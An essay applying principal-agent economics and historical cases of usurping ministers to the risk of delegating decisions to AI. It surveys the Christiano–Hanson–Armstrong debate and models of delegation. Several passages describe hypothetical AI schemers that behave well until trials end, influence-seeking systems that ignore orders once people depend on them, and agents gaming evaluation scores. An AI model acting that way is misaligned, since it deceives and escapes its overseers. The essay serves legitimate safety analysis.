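# Delegating decisions to more capable agents with different interests: the human record and what it implies for AI

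## The claim, its terms and the dispute it started

Delegation means handing a decision to someone else, often someone more capable. Patients leave their treatment to doctors, monarchs leave government to ministers, and trustees look after orphans' money. The more capable party should decide better, but may want something different. The German sociologist Max Weber thought this had worried rulers from early on, since they wanted to use their experts' knowledge without giving them power.

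Some writers on AI risk expect people to repeat the arrangement on a far larger scale, with AI systems in the minister's place, and to fare badly. Others think the long human record of ministers, doctors and trustees is evidence against that outcome. Both sides can cite real cases, partly because "badly" can mean quite different things.

### What "badly" can mean

A driver who knows nothing about brakes hears them grinding and leaves the car with a mechanic. In economics, the driver is the principal, who hands over a decision, and the mechanic is the agent, who decides or acts on the principal's behalf. The mechanic knows far more about cars. This is the capability gap, meaning how far the agent exceeds the principal in the knowledge, skill or reasoning that the decision needs. The term doesn't cover advantages in armed force, wealth or allies, which don't always go with greater capability.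 For example, a general who seizes a throne may be no wiser than the king.

The mechanic also earns more from a bigger job. Divergence of interests is the extent to which the agent would choose differently from the principal if both knew the same facts. The mechanic's interests diverge from the driver's if the mechanic wants to sell new brake discs when the old ones are fine, but not if the old ones are worn and the driver would stop objecting to new ones after learning that.

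Suppose an honest repair costs $200, which is also the least the mechanic would accept for it. The mechanic adds a set of discs that the car doesn't need and charges $350. The agency loss is the difference between what the principal gets and what an equally able and fully loyal agent would have delivered, which here is $150. The agency rent is what the agent gains beyond the least that would have made it take the job. If the discs and the time to fit them cost the mechanic $90, the rent is $60. The net result of delegation is how the principal fares compared with deciding alone. Working alone from online videos, the driver would have spent $600 on wrong parts before finding the fault, so the net result is a gain of $250, and the driver was right to go to the mechanic despite being cheated.

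The agency loss and the principal's net gain add up to what a loyal agent would have gained for the principal. A loyal mechanic would have saved the driver $400, of which $150 was lost to disloyalty and $250 remained as the driver's gain. A more capable agent can therefore increase both quantities at once. If the whole job were worth ten times as much and the agent skimmed the same share, the principal would lose ten times as much to the agent but also gain ten times as much overall. Delegation leaves the principal worse off than acting alone only when the agency loss exceeds everything the agent's ability adds. For example, a mechanic who sold the driver a needless gearbox and charged $900 in all would have caused an agency loss of $700 and left the driver $300 worse off than without a mechanic.

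Even then the driver has the keys back and can try another garage next time. Loss of position occurs when the principal can no longer take the decision back or replace the agent, and it can happen without any cheating. Suppose a retired couple put their savings into a trust they cannot revoke, under an honest manager who invests superbly. Their agency loss is zero and their net result is excellent, but they have lost their position. If the manager's successor is a fool, they can do very little about it.

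Researchers now apply this vocabulary to AI. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) uses it for agents built on large language models, and defines agency loss as the gap between the outcome the principal intended and what the system does. Comparing the outcome with what a loyal agent would have achieved is fairer to the agent. A driver may intend to pay $50 for new brakes, but no mechanic could do the job at that price, so the shortfall would not show whether the mechanic was loyal.

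### The argument about AI

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, published a compact version of the worry in 2024. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, written mainly by Katja Grace with Nathan Young and Josh Hart, has five steps ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future):

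1. AI systems will become far better than people at making decisions.
2. Wherever competence matters, people will therefore probably give most decisions to AI systems.
3. AI systems will often be able to take further decisions that nobody meant to give them, since better decision-making lets them manipulate the situation.
4. Once AI systems make most decisions, humans lose control of the future.
5. A future that humans do not control will be bad by human values.

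In the example of driving, a human driver may soon be a disadvantage and a rarity, and the same could happen wherever people now use their judgment. AI Impacts adds that machines might be superior because they are cheaper or faster, even if they don't think better, which widens the argument considerably. A firm might hand its purchasing to a system whose judgment is no better than its human buyers', simply because the system is instant and nearly free. The history of brilliant ministers is less relevant to such cases.

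None of the steps seems silly, but some are less secure than others. Making decisions is different from holding control. An autopilot makes nearly all the small decisions on a flight, but the airline still picks the destination. Losing control also doesn't guarantee a bad future. It did the retired couple no harm so long as their manager was good, so the final step needs a divergence of interests as well as a capability gap. The claim that AI systems will take decisions nobody gave them concerns something closer to usurpation, not delegation. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* gives a shorter version of the argument that leaves this claim out, so humans lose control only by giving it away.

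The main counterargument on the wiki page is that people already own software far superior to themselves and do not generally seem to lose power as a result, even though the software makes many "decisions". This is a good argument against the view that a capability gap alone makes people lose power. But this software far exceeds people only in narrow fields, its aims diverge little from its owner's, and it does not threaten the owner's position. A chess engine, for example, has no aims outside chess, and its owner can delete it. The software record is therefore weak evidence about agents that have broad abilities and aims of their own.

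The second reply in *Ten arguments* does involve divergent interests. Companies are more competent than individual people and would happily take all their customers' money, yet people mostly avoid being at their mercy. On this view, customers can do the same with AI systems by keeping track of which ones deserve trust and making them compete for users. That may well work if people can tell which systems deserve trust.

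### The young heir

Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, gave the best-known reason to doubt that people can safely delegate decisions to more capable agents in a guest post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes. She asks the reader to imagine being an eight-year-old whose parents have died and left them a trillion-dollar company, with no trusted adult to turn to. The child has to hire a grownup to run the company, invest the fortune and do the work of a parent, such as choosing a school and booking the dentist. The child can't see résumés or check references, and has to choose using whatever interview or work trial they can think up. Because so much money is at stake, a great many people apply.

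Some applicants are saints, who want to look after the child's long-term interests. Others are sycophants, who will do whatever pleases the child in the short term or satisfies the letter of the instructions. The rest are schemers, who want the company for their own purposes.

The child could ask each applicant to explain their plans and hire the one whose plans make the most sense. But an eight-year-old can't tell a good corporate strategy from one that merely sounds good. The child may hire a sycophant with a terrible plan, who then carries it out faithfully until the company collapses, and a schemer will say whatever gets the job. The child could instead demonstrate how they would make the decisions and hire the adult who decides most like them. But an adult who truly decides like an eight-year-old will ruin the company, and a schemer can imitate the child until their job is secure.

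Letting several adults run everything for a while and keeping the one who gets the best results is more promising, but it also fails, even if, as Cotra stipulates, nobody can seize the company during the trial. The child judges by happiness or the bank balance, and a sycophant will raise both in ways that create problems that surface years later. A schemer will behave well until the trial ends. By the time the child grows up and notices, there is a good chance that the money is gone and the child has no power to get it back. The child would then have suffered both a large agency loss and a loss of position.

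The child stands for a person training a powerful AI model. Training in deep learning, the method behind current AI, is in effect a search through possible models for one that performs well. Trainers choose mainly by behavior because they understand so little of what happens inside the models. A model that shares their goals, one that seeks their approval and one that is waiting for a chance to pursue its own goals could all score equally well.

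A test that every applicant passes doesn't change the child's odds of hiring a saint. If ninety-nine applicants in a hundred were saints, the child could pick one at random and do fine. Some of the tests are worse than picking at random. The imitation test, for example, rules out the saints, because a saint won't decide like an eight-year-old. The outcome therefore depends on who is in the pool, which the story can't settle. Cotra acknowledges this. As she describes them, optimists expect training to find something close to a saint fairly easily, or doubt that models will have long-term goals at all, while pessimists think training more naturally produces schemers.

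The analogy also depends heavily on the child having no friendly adult. Real orphans have relatives and courts that can help them. In a spoken version from 2023, which AI Impacts quotes, Cotra lets the child use references and says the choice can still be very hard without an adult ally. Optimists hope to create such an ally by rewarding some AI models for reporting on others. Pessimists reply that the reward won't motivate scheming models, and that once these models are collectively stronger than humans, they'll do better by cooperating with one another.

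### The twelve-year-old monarch

A debate in 2019 had already included another example of a rich child. The debate began that March with *What failure looks like*, by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Christiano thought the usual picture of catastrophe, in which a malicious machine suddenly overpowers its makers, was probably wrong. He expected a slower loss of control if people fail to make AI systems that are actually trying to do what their operators want.

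Machine learning is very good at achieving goals that people can measure quickly. A machine can learn by trial and error how to get Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether Alice would help bring about the society Bob wants. So as people hand over more of the world's work to machines, they get what can be measured instead of what they cared about. For example, reported crime falls because the police suppress complaints, and investors grow rich on paper while their advisers manipulate them into believing they are changing the world. Christiano accepts that people really would get richer for a while, and that there may never be a moment when everyone agrees something has gone wrong.

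He added a more abrupt danger. Any system that seeks influence will do well in training, because doing well in training is a good way to get influence. Such systems would make themselves useful until people could no longer recover from a widespread failure of automation, and then a war or a cyberattack might trigger that failure. It might also happen quietly, with generals giving an order one day and finding that the automated army ignores it. In both versions, the net result of delegation can look good for years while the principals' position gradually weakens.

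Robin Hanson's *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) replied to Christiano. Hanson, an economist, read him as predicting a colossal agency failure and said that the large literature on agency gave no support for one. Agents earn rents when others can't see everything they know and do. Hanson thought it plausible that rents and losses grow roughly in step with the activity, so that doing twice as much doubles both the value gained and the losses to agents. As in the mechanic example, the principal then keeps gaining. For AI to bring ruin, the losses would have to far outgrow the gains.

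According to Hanson, researchers have found many things that make delegation harder, including hidden information and hidden actions, noisy outcomes, impatience and fear of risk, agents who are hard to replace, and agents who can easily coordinate. They have not found that smarter agents are more trouble, all else equal. In the standard models, agents reason perfectly, and the losses are typically limited and modest. Hanson then asked readers to picture a rich child of twelve, perhaps a king or queen, looking for people to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He thought it far from obvious that the child would be worse off on average with an abler minister, or if the whole pool of possible ministers became abler, and he suspected the opposite. He said that anyone who thinks AI is radically different bears the burden of arguing for it.

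The argument seems weakest in its phrase "all else equal", because several items on Hanson's list plausibly get worse as the capability gap widens. A minister who thinks much faster than the monarch can hide more, and one who is more able than every rival is hard to replace. Christiano made a related point in reply. He argued that the standard models contain no capability gap, because they treat both the principal and the agent as perfect reasoners, and that a principal with limited reasoning should suffer much as one with limited information does. Hanson answered that a few models do pair a limited principal with a perfectly rational agent, without producing huge extra rents, and that people who believe in such an effect should build a model that has it.

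A more recent model complicates the claim that ability is harmless. *Advice and Competence* (2025), by Catherine Hafer, Dimitri Landa and a co-author, studies a leader who must trade off more frequent advice against more informative advice. The leader sometimes does best to choose an adviser of limited competence over a more capable one, but this result falls far short of showing that choosing the more capable adviser would be catastrophic.

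Christiano's other answer was about competition between kingdoms. If a neighboring king acquires much smarter advisers, the child must rely more and more on ministers to keep up, and cede more and more influence to them, until the competition is too complicated for a child to follow. This can happen without any minister betraying anyone. Comparing delegation with deciding alone doesn't reveal the harm, because deciding alone has become hopeless. Delegating is the right choice for the child at every step, yet the child ends up worse off than before anybody had such ministers. Hanson regarded a loss of relative standing as a separate and much older worry that Christiano's post had not been about.

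### Deposed kings and how to count them

In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* (2019), Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, took the young monarch more literally. He thought at once of Edward V of England, who was twelve when his protector, the future Richard III, deposed him and then probably had him killed. He also named the Guangxu Emperor of China, whom the Empress Dowager Cixi put under house arrest, and Athitayawong, a ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, whose chief administrator removed him after 36 days. Many adult emperors and tsars were overthrown too.

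Armstrong argued that economists study agents where institutions are strong and someone punishes egregious behavior. Where politics has lacked that protection, as it often has, agents betray their principals as much as they can get away with. If he is right, Hanson's reassurance assumes that institutions, or rival AIs, will hold powerful AI agents in check. Armstrong claimed only that nobody could count on these checks, not that he knew they would fail.

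This is a strong objection. A deposed king has lost his position entirely, and a theory that mostly measures shirking and overcharging does not capture that loss. But the examples don't show that ability was the cause. Richard had armed men and the office of protector, and a duller uncle with the same advantages might also have taken the throne. Guangxu was 27, not a child, when he lost to a woman who had dominated the court since before his reign began. Hanson likewise said that a few agency failures are hardly evidence that smarter agents cause bigger ones on average.

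A commenter on Armstrong's post put the objection in statistical terms. A list of rulers deposed as children has a huge selection bias because it leaves out the children who reigned safely to adulthood. And if ministers depose adult rulers too, the examples look like an argument against delegating to anybody, whereas the worry about AI is that a much smarter agent makes delegation much worse than usual. Testing that worry requires base rates, meaning the share of all child monarchs, and of all adult emperors, whom advisers depose. If the two rates are about the same, that is some evidence that a wider gap in wisdom does not make delegation worse. The commenter added that the ministers are about equally wise in both groups, so the comparison can't show what happens as the agent becomes wiser.

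Armstrong replied that he had used child rulers mainly because Hanson had, and that he wanted an example of an agency problem that economists seldom list. The commenter agreed that deposition doesn't fit the economic literature well, but still maintained the point about frequency.

The commenter was right about that, I think most readers would agree, though the comparison is less clean than it sounds.

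Besides being less wise than an adult king, a child king commands no soldiers, has fewer friends who owe him anything, and has a regent who already holds the crown's powers and must give them up when the king reaches a set age. If child kings do lose the throne more often than adults, any of these differences could be the reason, as well as lesser wisdom. Equal rates would be easier to interpret and would count in Hanson's favor.

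Another commenter in the same thread thought Hanson was wrong to ask whether abler agents are worse on average, because the fear about AI concerns the chance that at least one powerful system turns dangerous. Abler agents might produce better successes and more damaging failures, so that the average improves while the risk of catastrophe rises. A kingdom can recover from a bad king by replacing him, but if nobody could recover from an AI failure, a good average would be little comfort.

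### What would settle it

The most useful evidence would come from cases in which the capability gap varies while the divergence of interests, the law and the balance of force stay roughly the same. For monarchs, that means taking every reign in some set of kingdoms, counting how often ministers or regents removed their own ruler, and recording whether the minister or regent had troops. It would support Armstrong's side if even ministers without troops removed child rulers more often than adult ones. If the difference disappeared once force was accounted for, the children would have been vulnerable because they were weak rather than because they knew less than their ministers.

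Depositions, however, measure only the loss of position. A regent can keep a child safely on the throne and rob the treasury for ten years, or take the throne and govern well. Researchers need a usable comparison to measure agency loss and the net result, either a loyal agent of similar ability or a similar principal who decided alone. Historians rarely have one for a child ruler, but experiments can provide one. Researchers can pay an expert the same amount each time, vary only how much the client understands, and see who ends up with the money. They can do something similar with AI by giving weaker and stronger models the same conflict of interest under the same overseer.

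Hanson's position would be weakened if losses grew faster than gains as the gap in ability widened, or if principals with much abler agents regularly lost the power to dismiss them. It would be supported if losses stayed roughly proportional to gains and principals kept that power, especially where no court or rival protected those principals.

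## What economic models of delegation predict

Economists have modeled delegation for about half a century, mostly with owners and managers in mind. They usually assume that a court will enforce whatever the two sides agree to. Under that assumption, the models show fairly precisely where an agent's disloyalty comes from, how much it harms the principal, and when the principal should delegate anyway. The models are much less informative about agents who reason far better than their principals, because economists have seldom modeled such agents.

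### Hidden effort and hidden knowledge

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* gives the example of a miner who can dig hard or take it easy, and a mine owner who sees only how much gold turns up. A good find is worth $2,000 and a poor one $500. Hard digging brings a good find two times in three, and easy digging one time in three. On a fixed wage the miner takes it easy, so the owner pays as little as possible, which is zero because the miner has no alternative, and expects to make $1,000. If the owner instead promises $100 for a good find and nothing for a poor one, the miner digs hard and the owner's expected profit rises to about $1,433.

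Economists call this hidden action, or moral hazard. To separate the agency loss from the rent, suppose the miner needs $33 to make up for the effort of digging hard, and that $100 is therefore the smallest bonus that makes hard digging worthwhile. A loyal miner would dig hard for a flat $33 and leave the owner with $1,467. The agency loss is therefore $467 under the fixed wage but only $33 under the bonus. The miner earns no rent under the fixed wage but does under the bonus, which averages $67 for $33 of effort. A large rent therefore doesn't by itself show that delegation has gone badly.

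In 2020 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, asked why the miner should get any rent, pointing to a textbook model in which effort is hidden but the agent gets none. The answer depends on whether the owner can fine a miner who fails. If the owner could pay $67 for a good find and fine the miner $33 for a poor one, the miner would still dig hard but would earn, on average, only the cost of the digging. Agents with no money to lose are therefore more expensive to motivate. But fines also expose the agent to risk, and an agent who dislikes risk will want extra pay for bearing it. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal—Agent Analyses*, found it puzzling that, even allowing for this, real jobs so often pay a fixed wage.

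One explanation is that most agents have several tasks. If the miner must also maintain pit props that the owner can't inspect, a big bonus for gold may lead to more gold but a weaker roof, so the owner might do better with a smaller bonus. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) draws the same lesson for AI, that training hard on what people can measure may worsen what they can't. Christiano's worry about measurable goals is similar, and economists had reached the idea decades earlier.

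Hidden information, or adverse selection, arises when the agent knows something important before the deal that the principal doesn't. Say a job costs a builder either $100 or $150, and only the builder knows which. A customer who must have the job done has to offer $150, so a builder whose cost is $100 makes a $50 profit.

Monitoring can reduce these losses. If the mine owner could watch the digging, a $33 wage would be enough, so watching is worth up to $33 to an owner who pays the bonus and up to $467 to one who doesn't. Competition also helps, since two low-cost builders competing for the job will soon bid below $150. But none of this works without an enforceable contract. The miner has to believe the owner will pay the bonus, and the owner has to be sure the miner won't steal the gold.

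### The standard delegation model

The simplest models of delegation leave out money. Bengt Holmstrom began this line of work with *On The Theory of Delegation* (1980). For example, a town council might have to choose the height of a flood wall. The council knows only that the right height is between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Its loss is the square of the error, so doubling the error quadruples the loss. An engineer knows the right height but always prefers a wall that is taller by an amount b.

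A council acting alone does best to build to 1/2, and its average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. If it lets the engineer build freely, every wall is too high by b and the loss is b². A loyal engineer would reduce the loss to zero, so here all of b² is agency loss. The net gain from delegating is 1/12 − b², which is positive as long as b is below about 0.29.

It can usually do better by setting a maximum height. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) explains that the best limit is 1 − b, crediting earlier work by Melumad and Shibano. When the right height is below 1 − 2b, the engineer overshoots by b as before, which contributes (1 − 2b)b² to the average loss. When the right height is greater, the engineer builds to the limit, and the error ranges from b too high to b too low, which contributes (2/3)b³. The total is b² − (4/3)b³, for any b below 1/2.

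Alternatively, the council could keep the decision and ask the engineer for advice. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) models what a biased adviser will reveal. The council knows that the engineer exaggerates, so it discounts any precise figure, which gives the engineer a reason to exaggerate further. Only vague advice is credible, so the engineer in effect reports which of a few ranges contains the right height.

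With b at 0.1, there can be at most two ranges. The engineer says "low" if the right height is below 0.3, and the council builds to 0.15. Otherwise the engineer says "high" and the council builds to 0.65. When the right height is exactly 0.3, the engineer wants a wall of 0.4, which is halfway between the two, and so has nothing to gain by lying. The council's average losses under each arrangement are:

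| Arrangement | b = 0.1 | b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Council decides alone | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Engineer only advises | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| Engineer decides freely | 0.010 | 0.160 |
| Engineer decides up to a limit of 1 − b | 0.0087 | 0.075 |

When b is 0.4, free delegation is nearly twice as bad for the council as having no engineer. Advice is worthless, because the engineer would call for a high wall whatever the facts. But if the council can cap the engineer's choice at 0.6, delegating is slightly better than having no engineer.

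When b = 0.1, taking advice leads to three times the loss of free delegation, even though many people would feel safer taking advice than giving up the decision. In this model, free delegation does better whenever the advice carries any information. Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) shows more generally that a principal should prefer handing control to a better-informed agent over asking for advice, unless the conflict of interest is large relative to the principal's uncertainty. Keeping a veto is also usually worse for the principal than delegating fully, except when the conflict is extreme. So, other things equal, a principal who knows less has more reason to delegate.

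These results assume that the council can keep to its limit and that the engineer can't ignore it, so loss of position can't happen in the model. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* comes closer to describing such a loss. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions, which depends on who has the information. A council that can't follow the engineer's calculations has the formal authority to overrule them but little real authority. Trying to regain real authority has a drawback because, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out, an agent who expects interference has less reason to gather information. A principal may therefore even gain by staying ignorant.

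### Making the agent more capable

Hanson suspected that abler ministers would leave a young monarch better off. The flood-wall model supports him so long as greater ability doesn't increase the bias. Suppose the engineer knows the right height with probability q, and otherwise knows no more than the council. The council's expected loss from free delegation is (1 − q)/12 + b². (The formula is the same if q is the share of the variance in the right height that the engineer can predict.) Raising q reduces the first term, the loss from ignorance, without changing b², the loss from bias. With b at 0.1, the council does better by delegating than by deciding alone once q passes 0.12, and every further gain in ability helps.

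There is one odd exception. Anesi and Seidmann proved that if the council can restrict the engineer's choices, and delegation is worth anything at all, some less expert engineer will serve it better than a perfectly informed one with the same bias. Take b = 0.1 again, and an engineer who can tell only which fifth of the range contains the right height. The council permits just five heights: 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If the engineer knows that the right height is between 0.4 and 0.6, the wall they would like is 0.6. That is as far from 0.7 as from 0.5, so they may as well build to 0.5, which is what the council would choose. (Economists usually assume that ties go the principal's way.)

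The council's average loss is about 0.0033 with the less able engineer, compared with 0.0087 with the perfect expert under the best limit. The expert is harder to control because they can use fine distinctions that the other engineer can't see. This disadvantage of capability is small, since either engineer reduces the council's loss by more than 0.07. It also depends on exactly what the less able engineer doesn't know.

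The problem is more serious if the bias grows with ability, as it may. An engineer who knows more about flood walls may also know more ways to justify an oversized one. The following extension of the model is an illustration, not a result from the literature. Let b equal 0.4q, so that an ignorant engineer has no bias and a perfectly informed one has a bias of 0.4. The council's loss is now (1 − q)/12 + 0.16q². It falls from 0.083 to about 0.072 as q rises to 0.26, then increases. When q is about 0.52, the council would do equally well deciding alone, and with a perfectly informed engineer its loss is 0.16.

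In this example, the losses from bias grow with the square of the engineer's ability, while the gains from knowledge grow only in proportion to it. Hanson thought AI pessimists needed to show this pattern and hadn't. But it results from the choice of 0.4, which is arbitrary. If b were 0.2q, each increase in ability would help the council, up to perfect knowledge. Even with 0.4, a council that could hold the perfectly informed engineer to a maximum of 0.6 would lose only 0.075, slightly less than it would lose by deciding alone. Greater ability does serious harm here only if the engineer's self-serving options multiply quickly as ability rises and the council can't close them off.

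### What the literature leaves out

In 2020 Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson asked whether the economics of agency was evidence against Christiano's scenario. They consulted several economists and concluded that it did little to settle the question.

One problem was that agency rent doesn't capture the main harm in Christiano's scenario. He said that AI systems might earn only ordinary rents, and that the main harm would come later, when they used their accumulated wealth and influence to shape the future. Standard models don't cover that later period. For example, a bodyguard might earn an ordinary rent, then spend his pay on a gun and shoot his employer with it. The rent wouldn't include the employer's loss.

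They also searched extensively for models in which the principal is less rational than the agent, and talked to contract theorists, but found only two papers. Economists who study limited reasoning tend to assume that both sides are equally limited, or that the agent is the limited one, as when an ordinary person signs a contract drafted by a sophisticated firm. The models are also brittle, because slightly different assumptions about how effort affects results can completely change the best contract. Findings about managers or insurers may therefore not carry over to AI.

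Nearly all the models assume enforceable contracts. Carlier and Davidson thought this assumption mattered less than Armstrong did, because they expected people to promptly stop using AI systems that nobody could hold to an agreement. A commenter doubted that people would stop so promptly. That doubt seems right, since agents like Cotra's schemers would give people no early reason to stop.

Unawareness, where the principal does not know that some of the agent's possible actions exist, is harder still to handle. Many stories about AI accidents take this form. In one from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, people ask a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans, and it does so with a chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the air. A standard model can't show how likely such a surprise is, because it assumes that the principal knows every action the agent could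 take. Some models do include unawareness, but Carlier and Davidson thought their results mostly restate their assumptions. In one of them, an employer doesn't realize that a worker can inflate short-run results at the expense of later ones, and the result is that the worker does so and the employer is worse off.

Hanson objected to much of this in the comments. He denied calling the literature strong evidence against large rents and said he had only been assigning the burden of argument. He argued that people could complain about unproven assumptions in any theory. Real employers are unaware of many things, he said, and if models that leave out unawareness explained real agency problems badly, economists would have had good reason to build better ones. He added that a model can be useful even if its conclusions follow quickly from its assumptions, as with supply and demand.

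He is right about usefulness, but the argument from what economists chose to study is weaker. Economists try to explain the employers they can observe, and none of those employers has hired anything far more intelligent than all of humanity. Carlier and Davidson conceded that unawareness on such an unfamiliar scale counted against the accident scenario, but argued that such unawareness would follow fairly naturally from a sudden and enormous gap in intelligence.

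Hanson had mentioned to Christiano models in which the principal's reasoning is limited and the agent is perfectly rational. Wei Dai asked which models he meant, having found none in five review papers that Hanson had cited. Hanson sent search links and three papers. Wei Dai replied that in all three, either only the agent had limited reasoning or both sides had it equally. Such models may well exist, but without them Hanson's claim that a gap in reasoning does little harm had no visible support.

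### Newer models with weaker principals or AI agents

Economists have since done some of the missing work. Auster and Pavoni (2024), in *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness*, study an agent who knows of feasible actions that the principal has never thought of. Under some conditions, the agent does best by withholding relevant options. This makes the agent's choices harder to steer, so the principal accepts higher rents. An agent's greater knowledge can therefore raise its rents, much as Christiano suspected.

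In the same model, if the agent can later propose an action that the original contract couldn't describe, the principal draws only rough conclusions from the proposal and accepts a great many such proposals, which benefits both sides. This result is hard to see from Auster and Pavoni's assumptions alone, so unawareness models seem more promising than Carlier and Davidson expected. The models still can't show whether a real AI system has a catastrophic option that nobody has thought to forbid.

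*Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses what is in effect the flood-wall model, but supposes that the council has no idea how likely each height is and so judges every rule by its worst case. If the council builds to 1/2 on its own, it could lose as much as 1/4. If it delegates freely, it loses b² whatever the right height is. Free delegation is therefore the best fixed rule for any b up to 1/2. A council that knew the odds would rather act alone than delegate freely once b passed 0.29.

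A fixed limit no longer helps, because any fixed rule that responds to the engineer's knowledge will in some cases produce a height that is off by the full bias. The council can do better by randomizing. When b is 1/2, it can build to 1/4 with probability 1/3 and otherwise let the engineer choose any height from 1/2 to 1, which cuts the worst-case loss from 1/4 to 3/16. Here too, a principal who knows less should delegate more readily. But the council needs to know an upper bound on the engineer's bias, and people may not have one for AI.

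*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) drops that requirement and considers an AI system that may be either loyal or hostile. Suppose a hospital knows that a risky treatment works for 40 percent of patients. Treating a patient scores +1 if the treatment works and −1 if it doesn't, so a hospital with no further information treats nobody and scores zero. The hospital then gives the AI system an extra fact about each patient, which splits the patients into one group of 40 percent and another of 60 percent, and asks the system how that fact relates to the treatment's success.

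At best, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who would benefit, the AI system reports this truthfully, and the hospital averages 0.4 per patient. At worst, a hostile system reports that two thirds of the larger group would benefit. Two thirds of 60 percent is 40 percent, which matches the hospital's records, so the hospital can't detect the lie. It treats the larger group, helps nobody and averages −0.6. If these were the only two possibilities, the hospital should consult the system only if it thought the system was less than 40 percent likely to be hostile.

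Giving an AI system more information makes it more useful if it is loyal and more dangerous if it is hostile. Fudenberg and Liang propose limiting how many of a hospital's patients the system can affect. If a quarter of patients need treatment and the extra fact singles out only 1 percent of all patients, a hostile system can cause the hospital to treat at most that 1 percent wrongly, but the hospital gives up most of the possible benefit.

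Testing might reduce what the principal loses to a misaligned agent. Fudenberg and Liang describe a 2024 model by Chen and colleagues in which the principal mixes tests with real tasks. The AI system can't tell them apart and remembers its past imperfectly. With enough tests, misaligned systems either slip up or behave well to avoid detection, and the principal does as well as with a loyal agent. The child in Cotra's analogy, who must hire an adult to run a company, could have used such a test. But it works only if the scheming candidates never work out when the trial is over, and a much more capable agent seems more likely to do so.

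It is also unclear how far the classic remedies apply to AI. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that lawyers and economists developed incentives, monitoring and enforcement for human agents. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an AI agent has no interests of its own, so it won't shirk or try to expand its own domain. The principal can still get a bad result, because nobody can write down everything they want. An agent told to resolve support tickets quickly may close them unresolved. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* takes a different view, citing experiments in which language models pursued goals that nobody had assigned. This disagreement affects the choice of remedy, because a bonus can't motivate an agent that has no interests.

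Markets might discipline AI agents to some extent even without contracts. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms that hand computing capacity to AI agents that care partly about profit and partly about a score their owners don't value, such as passing an evaluation without writing working software. The owners can't enforce how the agents use it. When agents everywhere divert more capacity toward the score, firms have less useful AI work to combine with human labor, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Each remaining unit of useful AI work then becomes more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to divert less.

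Pinter also supposes that diversion raises the risk of an economy-wide disaster. That risk lowers the expected reward for useful work but not the reward for the score, so agents divert more. The economy can then settle at either a low or a high level of diversion. Pinter asked leading language models for plausible parameter values. Their central estimates gave a single outcome with relatively little diversion, but their adverse scenarios were much worse. These results are weak evidence about the real economy, but the model shows how competition could fail to protect principals when the damage falls on everyone.

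How closely an agent's interests must match the principal's depends on how many decisions the principal delegates. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) prove that a rational principal should trust an agent with every possible decision only if their values and beliefs are very nearly aligned. The principal would have to agree with the agent's preferences after learning exactly what the agent believed and wanted. For a limited set of decisions, delegating to a misaligned agent can be well worthwhile if the agent knows enough. Misalignment also varies with the person delegating. In the model from *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people with unusual preferences have less reason to delegate, because an AI system that suits the average person is a poor match for them.

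Herrmann and colleagues also consider "reach", the options open to the agent but not to the principal. Even an agent that tried to harm its principal could be worth appointing if the worst it could do were still better for the principal than the principal's own best option. Reach can also count against a loyal agent if its extra options keep leading it into more dangerous situations than the principal would have faced alone.

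## Rulers and the abler people who served them

In most economic models of delegation, an agent can waste the principal's money but can't take the principal's place, whereas real ministers and generals sometimes could. Some of the rulers discussed here lost their thrones to the people who served them, some kept the throne but lost its power, and some benefited greatly from an able minister.

These cases can show how agents displace rulers, but not how often, because of the selection bias one of Armstrong's commenters pointed out. In History Today's *Minor Monarchs*, the historian Emily Joan Ward counts nearly 100 rulers in Europe and Byzantium between 500 and 1500 who came to the throne before turning 15, few of them as famous as Edward V, whom Richard III deposed.

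### A slow takeover and a quick one

The Merovingian kings of the Franks lost their power over more than a century to their chief servants, the mayors of the palace. The mayor began as manager of the royal household. He also oversaw the king's estates and influenced who saw the king and who received land and office. When King Dagobert I died in 639, he left two small sons, and the mayors governed for them. Later mayors had the same opportunity under a series of young kings.

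Around 656 a mayor called Grimoald tried too early to take the throne for his family. He cut the hair of the king's young heir, as if to make him a monk, sent him to Ireland and made his own son king. A rival faction captured and killed Grimoald. His relatives recovered and were more patient. They led the armies, rewarded their followers with land and left the kings in place. When a king died in 737, the mayor Charles Martel ruled without one. His son Pippin later asked the pope whether a man with no power should have the title of king. The pope thought the title should go to the man with the power, and in 751 Pippin sent Childeric III, the last Merovingian king, to a monastery and took the crown.

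Einhard, who wrote the life of Pippin's son Charlemagne, describes the last Merovingians as long-haired figureheads who traveled by oxcart and gave ambassadors whatever answers their mayor had taught them. But Einhard was writing for the family that had deposed them. Records from about 710 show King Childebert III's court still ruling against the dominant mayor's son in disputes with an abbey. A determined king could perhaps have rebuilt his position then, but a generation later it was probably too late, because the soldiers owed their land to the mayor. It's hard to say whether the Franks gained from the change of dynasty. Charlemagne improved their schools and coinage, but he also fought brutal wars.

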